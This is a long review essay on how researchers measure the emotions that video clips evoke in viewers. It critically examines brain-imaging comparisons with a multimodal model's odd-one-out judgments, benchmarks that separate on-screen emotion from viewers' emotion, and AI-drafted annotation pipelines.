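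Horikawa and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared the emotion ratings with two other predictors of brain activity, one from a network trained to recognize objects and one from people's judgments of what each clip contained, such as cats, sports or an indoor setting. The object network tended to predict activity best in regions close to the senses. The emotion ratings predicted it best in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that combine information from many sources, and the content judgments tended to do best in the regions between. This places emotion mainly outside the visual cortex, unlike the EmoNet result.

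A list of features is a good control, but it can't describe everything in a clip. If the list records that a man is on a cliff but not that he is about to fall, the fear ratings will reflect the missing fact. They will then predict brain activity better than the list does, even in a region that registers only what is happening and not the emotion.

The brain activity may also reflect knowledge instead of feeling. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the regions where emotion ratings outperformed the alternatives overlap with a network people use to work out what others think and feel. A viewer who calmly recognizes that most people would find a landscape awe-inspiring might show much the same activity there. Brain recordings therefore still have this problem, which they were meant to avoid by replacing questionnaires.

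The accuracies are also low in absolute terms. A voxel counted as reliably predicted if the correlation between predicted and measured activity exceeded 0.111, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. Most of the rest may be noise, but nobody can calculate how much, because each person saw each clip only once. The researchers chose to show each clip once because it would no longer be surprising on a second viewing.

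### Choosing the odd one out

Changde Du and colleagues call the weak link between ratings and brain activity the "behavior-neural gap" and suspect that rating forms cause it. These forms make people fit a feeling to a list of words or numerical scales that someone else chose. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (September 2025), the team replaced the forms with a task that offers no emotion words.

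The task is to pick which of three clips evokes a response noticeably different from the other two. The clips might be the sledding near miss, a cyclist riding along the edge of a cliff, and a waterfall. Most people would presumably choose the waterfall. That answer doesn't name an emotion, but it is evidence that people respond more similarly to the sledder and the cyclist than to either of them and the waterfall.

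One answer reveals little, so the method needs many. The 2,180 clips that Du and colleagues used form 1.72 billion possible triplets. For every pair of clips, they picked a third at random three times, which gave 7,125,330 triplets, or 0.41% of the total. Watching them all would take a person about 30,000 hours, so they gave the task to Qwen2-VL, a multimodal language model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. It received the clips as video frames, about ten for a five-second clip. Llama 3.1, which takes only text, answered 5.5 million of the triplets from captions that people had written.

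With early versions of the prompt, Qwen2-VL tended to choose whichever clip came last. Placing the videos between two pieces of text removed this bias, and the model then chose the three positions about equally often. The final prompt still mixes two questions that researchers usually try to keep separate. It has the model act as an expert on the emotions "conveyed in videos", but the question it contains is about the response that each clip evokes.

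### From choices to 30 numbers

The next step converts the choices into an embedding, a list of numbers for each clip that places it in a space where similar clips lie close together. Here each list has 30 numbers, none of them negative. If **x**ᵢ is the list for clip *i*, the probability that *i* and *j* are the similar pair, which makes *k* the odd one out, is

exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)],

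where **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

With two numbers per clip instead of 30, the sledder might be at (1.5, 0), the cyclist at (1.2, 0.5) and the waterfall at (0, 1.6). The products are 1.8 for the sledder and the cyclist, 0.8 for the cyclist and the waterfall, and 0 for the sledder and the waterfall. The formula gives the waterfall a 65% chance of being the odd one out, the sledder 24% and the cyclist 11%.

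An algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large numbers pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few describe each clip. The numbers have no preset meanings, so Du and colleagues interpreted the 30 components afterwards by correlating each one with the human ratings. In the embedding from Qwen2-VL, one component correlates at 0.79 with craving and another at 0.63 with adoration. Others are vague, and the researchers set a low threshold for counting a component as interpretable, a correlation above 0.1 with any of the 48 rated items.

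The embedding predicted Qwen2-VL's choices on new triplets about 92% as well as was possible, given that the model didn't always repeat its own answers. It is therefore a faithful summary of those choices, but this doesn't show what they were based on.

### A closer match than human ratings

Du and colleagues compared the embeddings with the recordings from the five people in the 2020 study. They calculated how much the activity in a small sphere of voxels differed between every pair of clips, and correlated the resulting dissimilarity matrix with the one from an embedding. They repeated this with spheres throughout the brain.

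The embedding from Qwen2-VL matched brain activity better than the Llama 3.1 embedding or the human ratings did. The advantage was clear in high-level visual cortex and a motion-sensitive area, and also in the hippocampus and the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other people. In most voxels, the Qwen2-VL embedding matched activity better than the best set of human ratings, and in some its match was up to 160% of theirs. The pattern held in all five people.

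Two of the controls concern the human ratings. Category and scale ratings might each be incomplete, so the researchers combined them into one set of 48, and the model still did better. Reducing the ratings to a 30-number embedding might also have lost information, but the original ratings matched brain activity about as well as the embedding did. The researchers also repeated the comparison with all the clips, predicting each voxel's activity directly from the 30 numbers, and the trend again favoured the model.

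The direct prediction matters because the main analysis used only some of the clips. Du and colleagues kept the clips for which a statistical model best predicted the brain's response (the article gives both 100 and 1,000 as the number). They don't specify what information the statistical model used to make its predictions. If it used the numbers from Qwen2-VL, the selection would have favoured clips on which Qwen2-VL did well.

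### Human choices that no human made

No people made odd-one-out choices in the comparison that led Du and colleagues to conclude that such choices capture feelings better than rating forms do. For each triplet, the researchers used Cowen and Keltner's data to find the two clips with the most similar ratings, and recorded the third as the human choice. These simulated choices contain no information beyond the ratings, so if the forms distort feelings, the simulated choices do too.

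The human and model data therefore differ in both source and task, since people filled in rating forms while an AI system made choices. The model's lead could be due to the task, as Du and colleagues believe, or to the model. Asking Qwen2-VL to rate the same clips on the 34 categories would help to separate these explanations. If its ratings matched the brain recordings as well as its choices did, the task would not explain its lead. Having people judge even a few thousand triplets would also help, and the researchers call human judgments a valuable next step.

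The amount of data also differs, since only a small panel rated each clip, while Qwen2-VL judged each one in roughly 9,800 triplets. Random error in a small panel's ratings lowers their match with anything, including brain activity. The noise ceiling estimated earlier for amusement was 0.85, so if the whole public's average feelings matched activity in some region at 0.20, the panel's ratings would match it at only about 0.17. A model with no sampling error and a match of 0.18 would then match the brain better than the panel did, despite being a worse record of what the public feels.

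Noise of this size could produce a lead of about 18%. The effect is probably smaller, because a dissimilarity matrix pools many emotions and some of the error cancels. Noise wouldn't explain a lead of 60%, although that figure comes from the model's best voxels and must overstate its lead somewhat.

There were only five viewers, but each watched more than two thousand clips, so the result for each person is fairly solid. It is less certain how common the pattern is among people in general. If 45% of people showed the opposite pattern, five people chosen at random would all agree with the published result about 5% of the time. So it is reasonable to infer that the model's advantage holds for most people, at least with these clips.

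### Clips that look alike

A more serious objection is that Qwen2-VL may match the brain because it saw the clips. Two clips of waves breaking on a beach look alike, produce similar activity in the visual cortex, and probably rarely end up as the odd one out. All of this could happen even if the waves made nobody feel anything. The prompt may have encouraged the model to judge clips by what they show, because it told the model to describe the content of each clip before choosing.

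Suppose, for example, that brain dissimilarity in some region correlates at 0.30 with how different two clips look and at 0.20 with how different they make people feel, and that these two kinds of difference are uncorrelated. A perfect record of viewers' feelings would score 0.20. A model that captured only how the clips look would score 0.30, and one that combined looks and feelings equally would score about 0.35.

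The comparison with Llama 3.1 doesn't rule this out. Du and colleagues interpret its weaker match as evidence that a model needs visual experience to represent emotion as the brain does. But Llama 3.1 received only a sentence or so about each clip, which left out most of the colours, shapes and movements that the people in the scanner saw. It would therefore match their visual cortex less well than the other model even if it represented their feelings equally well. The two models also differ in size, maker and training data.

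A purely visual model would have been the right control. Du and colleagues could have used ResNet, an object-recognition network, or VideoMAE, which learns from unlabelled video. They derived odd-one-out choices from both, but compared those choices only with the human ratings, not with the brain scans. If VideoMAE had also matched brain activity better than the human ratings did, it would be hard to attribute Qwen2-VL's success to emotion.

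The advantage outside the visual cortex makes a purely visual explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because in the 2020 study the object network and the content judgments also predicted activity well beyond the visual areas.

*Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), a later study, points the same way. It used several kinds of machine-generated features to predict the brain activity of 66 people watching films. Visual features and scene descriptions each predicted activity in parts of the cortex. Features for social content did not do so anywhere in the cortex, and on average their predictions were worse than guessing the mean. This shows that a model's output can predict brain activity through what is on the screen while its social judgments contribute nothing. The study followed films over time instead of comparing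 short clips, so it isn't a direct test of the Qwen2-VL embedding.

Du and colleagues also edited some clips by changing one component at a time. Lowering the component for sexual desire turned a runway model's underwear into a formal dress, and raising one for fear made a vehicle leap through a peaceful campfire. They consider this evidence that the components encode what produces an emotional response. The edits show that the components correspond to visible things, but the researchers used Qwen2-VL, the model that had supplied the original choices, to judge whether the emotion had changed. They did not ask people how the edited clips made them feel.

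### Better match, worse record

If a closer match to the brain meant a better record of feeling, the embedding from Qwen2-VL should also agree better with what viewers reported. It doesn't. Du and colleagues tested how well each embedding recovers a clip's top human emotion category, counting three guesses. Llama 3.1 got 72.4% and Qwen2-VL 70.1%, so the model with the weaker match to the brain did at least as well on the reports. (The embedding made from the human category ratings got 98.6%, as it should, because the answers came from the same ratings.)

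The components' labels also leave out some emotions that viewers reported. Amusement is among the labels of only one of the 30 components from Qwen2-VL, with a correlation of 0.15, and relief, the main response to the sledding clip, is among the labels of none. The embedding may still preserve such an emotion as a mixture of several components, but a researcher who replaced the ratings with these 30 numbers would have no obvious way to find it.

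Two sets of ratings can also both predict brain activity but in different regions, which a single figure for "brain alignment" would not show. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) used human ratings and several models' ratings separately to predict brain activity during cartoons. The different models' ratings predicted activity in mostly the same regions, but these overlapped only to a limited extent with the regions that the human ratings predicted.

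Brain activity during a clip partly reflects seeing it, recognizing what happens, moving the eyes and guessing what others would feel. Matching any of these raises a model's score, so a closer match to the brain is not a reason to trust the model's account of a feeling over the viewers' own. Neuroscientists who want to predict brain activity may still find a model's similarity judgments more useful than viewers' ratings.

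Researchers could learn more about feelings from brain scans if the people scanned also reported their own. If one of them found the sledding clip funny while the panel reported relief, her scan might show whether she really responded differently. Researchers could predict her report from the panel's average and the look of the clip, then check whether adding her brain activity improves the prediction. They could run the same test with a model's embedding. If the embedding improved the prediction, it would contain information about her feelings that was missing from the panel's ratings, whereas a better match with activity in her visual cortex could just mean that the model had processed the same clip.

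## What a person on screen shows and what a viewer feels

Most tests of emotion recognition measure how well a system identifies the emotions of the person in a video, not the viewer's. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as inferring people's emotional states from signals such as speech, text and facial expressions. Because datasets of expressed emotion are large and plentiful, a developer may rely on such a test even when the goal is to predict viewers' reactions.

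*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes four datasets in which raters labelled the emotion of the person on screen. MELD contains about 13,000 lines of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and CAER has 13,201 clips from 79 television shows. DFEW has about 16,000 clips from more than 1,500 films, and MAFW has 10,045 clips from films, television and online video. Raters chose from seven categories in MELD, CAER and DFEW, and from eleven in MAFW. The ten raters of each DFEW clip agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

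### Characters and viewers in eight films

*Corpus Development for Affective Video Indexing* (2012) distinguishes three ways a video can produce an emotion in viewers. In contagion, viewers catch the emotion they see. In empathy, they follow a character's situation and judge it as the character does. In induction, they react to the event for reasons of their own, as when a calm politician on television says something that angers them. The emotion shown on screen is a good predictor of the viewer's emotion in contagion and often in empathy, but not in induction.

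Tian, Muszynski and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing Induced Emotions of Movie Audiences*, measured how closely viewers' emotions match those the characters show. They used eight films from LIRIS-ACCEDE for which ten viewers had continuously recorded their own valence and arousal. They then had 129 online workers rate the characters' emotions in 870 lines of dialogue, with at least ten ratings per line.

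The correlation between the characters' valence and the viewers' was 0.345. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, then when a character seems happier than usual, viewers also feel better than usual about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For arousal the correlation was −0.095, so how agitated viewers felt was almost unrelated to how agitated a character seemed.

The true correlations are probably somewhat stronger than these. Both sets of averages contain noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero. Viewers also need a moment to react, and the average line lasted only two to three seconds, so some of the response to one line may be counted as a response to the next. Neither problem would easily hide a strong correlation for arousal.

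*Recognizing Induced Emotions of Movie Audiences from Multimodal Information*, a longer version of the study by Muszynski, Tian and colleagues, reports that raters disagreed more about the characters' feelings than viewers did about their own. This is surprising, because researchers usually consider expressed emotion more objective. The raters judged short pieces of dialogue while the viewers watched whole films, which may explain part of the difference. Muszynski and colleagues also found that the characters' emotions help to predict the viewers', so expressed emotion is useful as one input, though it can't replace the viewers' own answers.

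### Tracking a character in VEATIC

Ren, Ortega and colleagues (2023) collected much more detailed ratings of expressed emotion for *VEATIC*, a dataset of 124 clips lasting from 10 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds. They took 104 clips from Hollywood films, 15 from home videos and 5 from documentaries or reality television, and removed the sound.

Before each clip, observers saw a picture with the target character circled. A square grid then lay over the video, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other, both running from −1 to 1. Observers moved the mouse around the grid to show how the character felt from moment to moment. If the mouse stayed still for ten seconds, the grid flashed as a reminder. Half the observers had the axes swapped, so that a habit such as moving the hand sideways would not always affect the same scale.

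Between 25 and 73 of the dataset's 192 annotators rated each clip, about 60 on average. Their ratings of a clip had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 on both scales, an eighth of the full range. The standard error of a clip's average rating is therefore about 0.03 with 60 annotators, and would be 0.11 with five. Only one annotator's ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the average of everyone else's, although 0.2 is a low threshold.

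Thirteen of VEATIC's clips appear twice, with a different target character each time. In a clip of two people arguing, one might look pleased and the other hurt, and VEATIC would have separate ratings for each. A viewer has only one set of feelings about the argument, which can't match both characters.

VEATIC contains one measure of the observers' own response. After most clips, they rated their enjoyment from 1 to 9, and the average was 4.98. Ren and colleagues don't compare these ratings with the characters' emotions. Correlating each clip's average enjoyment with its character's average valence would be an easy way to check how far viewers' feelings differ from the character's, though enjoyment is not the same as feeling happy.

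### Reading a character nobody can see

Ren and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings. They scored it with the concordance correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but also penalizes predictions that are too high, too low or too spread out. The model scored 0.67 for valence and 0.63 for arousal with the whole picture, 0.51 and 0.57 with only the character visible, and 0.62 and 0.61 with only the surroundings.

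The surroundings seem to be more useful than the character for predicting how the character feels, but the test favoured the surroundings. The researchers trained the model on the first 70% of each clip and tested it on the rest. The same rooms and lighting therefore appeared in both parts, and the model could match them to roughly how the character had felt earlier in the clip.

Experiments with people give better evidence. *The Role of Visual Context in Emotion Recognition* (Chen, 2020) reports a series of experiments that Chen and David Whitney first published as *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons*. They blurred one character's face and body in silent film clips and asked 33 people to track that character's feelings on a valence-arousal grid. Another 32 people tracked the same character without the blur. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.76 for valence and 0.73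 for arousal.

A correlation of 0.35 remained after the researchers controlled for the visible partner's ratings, which suggests that observers were not only tracking that partner.

In a second experiment, separate groups rated the full clips, the character alone and the surroundings alone. Of the variation in full-clip ratings that these partial views explained, 58% could be explained by either view, 21% only by the character and 15% only by the surroundings. Ratings from a control group that saw just the moving blur added 1.5%. The surroundings contributed about the same amount when nobody else was in the scene. In home videos and documentaries, the surroundings' share was 23% and the character's was 18%, so the result doesn't depend on film directors' choice of scenery.

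The high correlations are between group averages, and one person's ratings are much less predictable. Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025), in *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, had the same people rate clips in all three versions. A person's full-view ratings correlated at 0.55 with their ratings of the character alone and at 0.48 with their ratings of the surroundings alone. Combining the two raised the correlation to about 0.59, and a plain average did about as well as one that gave more weight to the less ambiguous view.

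Software that analyses only faces therefore misses some of the information observers use to judge a character's emotions. But surroundings also affect viewers' own feelings, and can push them in the opposite direction from their judgments of the character. *The audience who knew too much* uses six excerpts from Harold Lloyd's silent comedies in which a character believes something the audience knows is false. If a character strolls happily towards an open manhole he hasn't seen, viewers become tense but his mood doesn't change. A model that detects the manhole and predicts fear is wrong about the character's emotion, though it may be right about the audience's.

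### Eight older datasets with new labels

E3mo-Bench contains 12,314 questions on 2,524 videos, covering both expressed and evoked emotion. For expressed emotion, Gao and colleagues took clips from DFEW, MELD, CAER and MAFW. For evoked emotion, they used LIRIS-ACCEDE, the film-prediction contest MediaEval, a collection of user videos called VideoEmotion, and VGGSound, a general collection of videos with sound. The researchers annotated the videos again because the older datasets lacked the kinds of label they wanted.

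The new labels consist of a short list of emotion words and scores from 1 to 9 for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). The list is open-vocabulary, meaning it isn't limited to a few fixed categories.

Fifteen volunteers labelled 400 of the videos directly. They chose from 130 emotion words, could add their own, and rated the videos on all three scales. The researchers kept 383 of these videos as reference points, which they call Golden Anchors.

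AI models drafted the word lists for the other 2,141 videos. One model described the picture and another described the sound. GPT-5.4 compared the two descriptions, sent both models hints about what to check again, and turned their revised answers into a list of emotions with an explanation. People then checked every list. Checking a draft is much faster than writing a list from scratch, but a checker is more likely to approve a plausible word than to notice that a better one is missing.

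### From comparisons to scores

For the three scales, Gao and colleagues had people compare two videos at a time, on one scale only. Annotators of evoked emotion compared their own responses, and annotators of expressed emotion compared the people on screen. They could answer that the first was higher, that the second was higher, or that the two were similar. The method, Bayesian Pairwise Alignment, turns these answers into scores as follows:

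1. Each video gets a starting score between 2 and 8, based on published ratings of the emotion words that the AI models chose for it. The anchors keep the scores that the volunteers gave them.
2. A program picks the pairs. Half contain videos with similar but uncertain scores, 30% compare a video with an anchor, and 20% link videos whose scores are far apart.
3. At intervals, the program recalculates all the scores to make the collected answers as probable as possible, with a penalty for moving a score away from its starting point.
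4. Annotation stops when the average uncertainty of the scores falls below 0.4.

If a video has score *s* and an anchor has score *a*, the probability that an annotator rates the video higher is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *a* − *δ*)),

where *δ* makes room for "similar" answers and starts at 0.5. For a video at 5 and an anchor at 6, this gives 18%. The same formula with *s* and *a* exchanged gives 62% for the anchor, which leaves 20% for "similar".

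The program also estimates how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that someone with a reliability of 0.7 answers properly 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. For that person, the 18% becomes 0.7 × 18% + 10%, or about 23%. A surprising answer from an unreliable person therefore changes the scores less.

Suppose nine reliable people compare a video's pleasantness with that of an anchor at 6. Five find the video more pleasant, two find it similar and two find it less pleasant. These answers alone would put the video at about 6.7. With the penalty at the strength that Gao and colleagues used, the result also depends on the video's starting score, which is derived from the AI models' words. The video ends up at 6.0 if it started at 5, and at 6.8 if it started at 7.

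Nine comparisons per score is realistic, since the annotators made 35,639 comparisons for 2,141 videos and three scales, or between nine and ten per score. The AI models' choice of words evidently still influences the final numbers somewhat. More comparisons per video or a weaker penalty would reduce this influence.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by hiding the scores of most anchors and recovering them from comparisons. The recovered scores correlated closely with the volunteers' ratings, at 0.90. The test covered only expressed valence, so it doesn't show that the method works as well for evoked emotion, where annotators have to compare two of their own feelings. The estimated cost was about 60% of the cost of ordinary ratings.

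### Scores on the two halves

The researchers tested 16 models. In one task, the models answered questions about one video or a pair of videos. In another, they listed emotion words, and the score measured how close those words were to the reference list. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Questions, evoked | Questions, expressed | Words, evoked | Words, expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
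| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 61.7% | 61.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.1% | 61.4% | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.5-VL | 58.1% | 62.4% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| EEmo-Logic | 58.4% | 57.2% | 50.8% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 47.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.1% | 40.1% | – | – |

Most of these models did slightly better on questions about expressed emotion, but all five were better at naming evoked emotion. Gao and colleagues suggest that facial expressions are harder to interpret in fine detail. But the two halves contain different videos, which could just as well explain the gap. For example, if the evoked half has many peaceful landscapes, a model can score well there with a few words such as "calm".

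GPT-5.4 was the best of the 16 models at naming emotions on both halves. This may reflect real ability, but it also drafted the word lists for 85% of the videos, which probably raised its scores. Newer models have since replaced it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these scores don't show what the best current models can do.

On the questions, the 16 models' scores on the expressed-emotion and evoked-emotion halves correlate at about 0.94. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a score on one predicts a score on the other, because the weakest models were close to guessing on both halves, and a model that can't follow a video will fail any question about it. The correlation shows that general ability matters for both tasks, but not what a good model does when a character and a viewer feel different things, because no video has labels for both.

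Gao and colleagues report the reliability of the 15 volunteers' average for the three scales. The square root of that reliability is a rough ceiling for models. They also combined five models into a committee that compared pairs of videos, as the annotators had. The table shows results on the anchors.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the human average | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
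| Ceiling for a perfect model | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni, evoked | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Omni, expressed | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Committee, evoked | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Committee, expressed | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The researchers conclude that dominance is hard for every method, but it was hard for the volunteers too. A reliability of 0.56 for 15 people means that the ratings of any two of them correlate at only about 0.08, compared with 0.35 for valence. On evoked emotion, the committee reaches about 80% of the ceiling on all three scales, so its lower score for dominance mostly reflects noisy ratings. Qwen3-Omni alone reaches only about half of the ceiling for dominance, so it does predict dominance poorly.

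The reliability figures pool ratings of the emotion a character shows with ratings of the emotion a viewer feels. If people agree less about their own feelings than about a character's, the highest score a model can be expected to reach on viewers' feelings is lower than the table suggests, and models are closer to it than they appear. The researchers could settle this by calculating separate figures from the ratings they already have.

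### Sorting videos by faces

Gao and colleagues used a face detector to help sort videos into two halves, one for expressed emotion (visible faces) and one for evoked emotion (no visible faces). They dropped videos with an ambiguous result because they wanted to make clear whose emotion each question was about.

Videos that show faces also evoke feelings in viewers, and many of the strongest reactions are to other people. A test of evoked emotion that avoids faces will include few marriage proposals, reunions or humiliations. It also can't show whether a model confuses the viewer's feelings with a character's, because there is often no character. Even without visible faces, people in a video can express emotion. In Chen's experiments, observers agreed well about the feelings of people whose faces they couldn't see.

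The sorting also means that a model could score nearly as well on both halves without using the wording of the question. It could describe the person whenever it detects a face and describe the mood of the scene otherwise.

Dividing clips into expressed and evoked halves fails when a character and the viewer feel different things, as with a villain's joy. If a man laughs as he locks someone in a cellar and his face is clearly visible, the clip goes into the expressed half, and "joy" is a correct answer. Viewers probably feel dread or anger, but the benchmark doesn't test for that. If the camera shows only the cellar door while he laughs, the clip may go into the evoked half, where "dread" is correct and his joy isn't recorded. A model can label both versions correctly without having to distinguish his feelings from the audience's.

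About 30% of the 2,141 videos are deliberately hard, with mixed emotions or a conflict between picture and sound. Cheerful music over a sad scene, for example, makes it harder to work out what viewers feel, but it doesn't test whether a model can distinguish viewers' feelings from those of the person on screen. One of Gao and colleagues' examples, a newborn crying softly in a hospital cot, comes closer to testing this. The label for viewers includes tenderness, serenity and concern, none of which the baby presumably feels, but the benchmark has no label for the baby's feelings.

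Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study how the character's emotion relates to the viewer's within a video, and propose a future subset with both labels. That subset should include enough clips where the two emotions differ, with those clips scored separately. If the character and the viewer feel the same in 70 of 100 clips, a model that always reports the character's emotion can score 70% on evoked emotion while getting the other 30 clips wrong.

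Researchers could start with VEATIC's 13 repeated clips, which already have ratings for two characters each. They would only need to show the clips to new viewers and ask what they felt. They could then test a model on the same footage three times, once for each character's emotion and once for the viewer's, and the model could not tell from the footage alone whose emotion to predict.

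## Timed annotations and audience reactions as labels

The sledding clip probably frightens viewers before it relieves them, but a single set of ratings per clip doesn't record the order. Three datasets published in 2026 use other kinds of label. DAR, the dataset in *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, divides clips into timed segments and labels each with an emotion and a cause. *Video2Reaction* turns social-media responses to film scenes into a distribution of emotions. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people watching videos to test whether a model can connect a visible reaction with the event that caused it. Language models named the emotions in DAR's segments and in the responses that *Video2Reaction* uses, so it isn't immediately clear whose feelings these labels record.

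### From three emotions to a timeline

DAR contains 15,087 clips from VCE, cut into 36,908 segments that last 5.8 seconds on average. AI models wrote the annotations in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes where one event ends and the next begins. A program then moves each boundary to the nearest cut in the film if there is one within half a second, and another model, InternVL3.5, checks the segments that don't line up with a cut.
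2. Qwen3-VL describes what has changed since the previous segment.
3. Qwen3-VL receives this description, the previous segment's emotion and the three strongest emotions from the VCE panel's ratings of the whole clip. It writes candidate emotions for the segment, each with a reason. Neighbouring segments with the same emotion become one.
4. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-Omni grade the answers and return weak ones for rewriting.

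One published example comes from a motorcyclist's camera. It is labeled horror for the first 4.6 seconds, as a car stops in the rider's path, then empathic pain until 10.6 seconds, after the collision, and finally surprise, because the rider gets up and punches the car's windscreen. This sequence is a plausible response, but the VCE raters described their response to the whole clip, so any who reported surprise may have felt it ten seconds earlier, when the car stopped.

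The method can also turn disagreement between people into a change over time. Suppose twelve people watch a skateboarder do a trick and fall. Six feel only amusement and six feel only empathic pain. Qwen3-VL receives both emotions as candidates and could reasonably assign amusement to the trick and empathic pain to the fall. The timeline would then show amusement followed by empathic pain, although none of the twelve viewers felt both.

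Some of the timelines may follow the person on screen instead of the viewer. The most prominent transition in DAR is from craving to satisfaction. In a cooking video, that is what happens to someone who wants a dish and then eats it, but the viewer gets nothing to eat. (Viewers can of course find it satisfying to see a dish finished, so the label isn't necessarily wrong.)

### Checking the labels and the reasons

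Three experts checked all 1,441 test clips and a sample of the training clips. They disagreed with the emotion label in 3.1% of cases and found a boundary that was off by more than half a second in 2.4%.

These error rates are surprisingly low for a choice among 27 emotions. On a typical clip in Cowen and Keltner's collection, only about half the raters ticked the most popular category. Three people labelling DAR's segments from scratch would be unlikely to match a model 97% of the time, so the experts were presumably judging whether each label was acceptable. That check is useful for catching blunders, but it doesn't show that "surprise" describes the last segment better than "anger" or "amusement".

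A well-written reason may also make a label look better than it is. In a separate test, five experts graded explanations from several models on 100 videos. They gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 to DAR-R1, a model trained on DAR, even though only 28.6% of its predictions on the test set matched the reference in both emotion and time. Many of the other predictions may have been good alternatives, and the experts may also have been grading how coherent the explanations were. In training, DAR-R1's reward for reasoning depended only on writing about 120 words and not repeating the previous explanation.

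Like StimuVAR's explanations, the reasons in DAR are a model's guesses, not viewers' own. Researchers could test the times and emotions by stopping each clip at the end of a segment and asking new viewers what they feel. Twelve viewers for each of the roughly 3,500 test segments would give about 42,000 answers, around 5% of the number collected for VCE. Testing whether a stated reason caused the emotion would require an edited clip, such as one in which the motorcyclist gets up without punching anything.

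### Testing the annotator's relatives

Shou and colleagues see promise in building datasets through pipelines in which AI models write emotion labels and the reasons for them. *EmoS* (2026) warns that relying on such annotations without rigorous human checking introduces invented details into the reference labels. Even a checked label can reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote it, which gives related models with the same tendencies an advantage in the test.

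DAR's results are consistent with this. A predicted emotion counts as correct only if it matches the reference label and the two time spans have an overlap of at least 0.5. Overlap is the time the spans share divided by the total time they cover. If the reference label is empathic pain from 4.6 to 10.6 seconds and a model predicts it from 5 to 12, the spans share 5.6 of the 7.4 seconds they cover, an overlap of 0.76. The table shows some of DAR's results.

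| Model | Correct number of segments | Average overlap | Correct emotion and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | 24.3% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion parameters | 26.0% | 39.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 25.4% | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 29.2% | 48.2% | 17.9% |
| DAR-R1 | 41.5% | 52.3% | 28.6% |

The four Qwen models not trained on DAR scored between 14.9% and 17.9% in the last column, and no other model without DAR training scored above 11.5%. Several of the others are old, which explains part of the gap. But Qwen2.5-VL beat the larger and newer InternVL3.5 with only slightly better timing. This could be because a Qwen model wrote the labels, or because Qwen models are better at this task. Only labels from people could distinguish between these explanations.

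Qwen3-VL chose the labels from three emotions that the human panel had reported, which limits how far its own biases could shape them. When the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had to find the segments itself and label them without that list, it agreed with the reference only 17.9% of the time. Timing errors must account for many of the failures. Supplying the correct segments and asking only for the emotions would show how many.

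DAR-R1 is Qwen2.5-VL further trained on DAR, which nearly doubled its score. It may have learned more about viewers or about how Qwen3-VL labels them. It also beat four other emotion models on a separate dataset of longer videos, scoring 13.2% on the easiest setting against 7.9% for the next best. This suggests it learned something general about when emotional moments occur, though both scores are low.

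### The people who comment

*Video2Reaction* covers more than 10,000 short film segments and uses unsolicited reactions to them from social media. A two-stage process uses open-source language models to turn these comments into a distribution of emotions for each segment. The researchers automated the labeling partly because reactions change over time and software can process new comments cheaply.

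In a blind check, people judged 86% of the pipeline's output correct. The remaining errors matter more if they all shift the labels toward the same emotion. For example, someone who writes "I'm crying" under a comedy scene is usually laughing. If 80 of 100 comments express amusement and a model misclassifies 11 of them as sadness, a scene that saddened nobody gets a sadness share of 11%, and collecting more comments won't lower it. *MVIndEmo*, an earlier dataset built from TikTok comments, combines three models to reduce such errors. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but all three may classify the same joke by its literal meaning.

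Even a perfect reading of the comments would recover only the feelings of viewers who commented. Suppose 700 of 1,000 viewers find a scene pleasant and 1% of them comment, while the other 300 are angry and 10% of them comment. The scene gets 7 pleasant comments and 30 angry ones, so the label is 81% anger even though only 30% of viewers were angry.

The bias is hard to correct because it apparently doesn't always go the same way. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) describes an app in which people voted on how happy they were and could add a comment. People who commented were more likely to have voted "great" than those who only voted, and people who included an emoji were even more likely to. Among comments of more than 20 characters, however, longer comments came from people who reported being less happy. The app's users weren't rating films, so the sizes of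 these effects may not carry over. But the study includes happiness ratings from people who didn't comment, which datasets of comments usually lack.

Commenters also respond to one another. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) analysed 92,412 messages from YouTube live chats and found that other messages drove most emotions more than outside events did. Surprise and fear were exceptions, especially in chats about sport and podcasts. People commenting on a film scene have more time to think than those in a live chat, but they can often read earlier comments first. If 25 comments build on one joke, they are much weaker evidence than 25 separate answers to a questionnaire.

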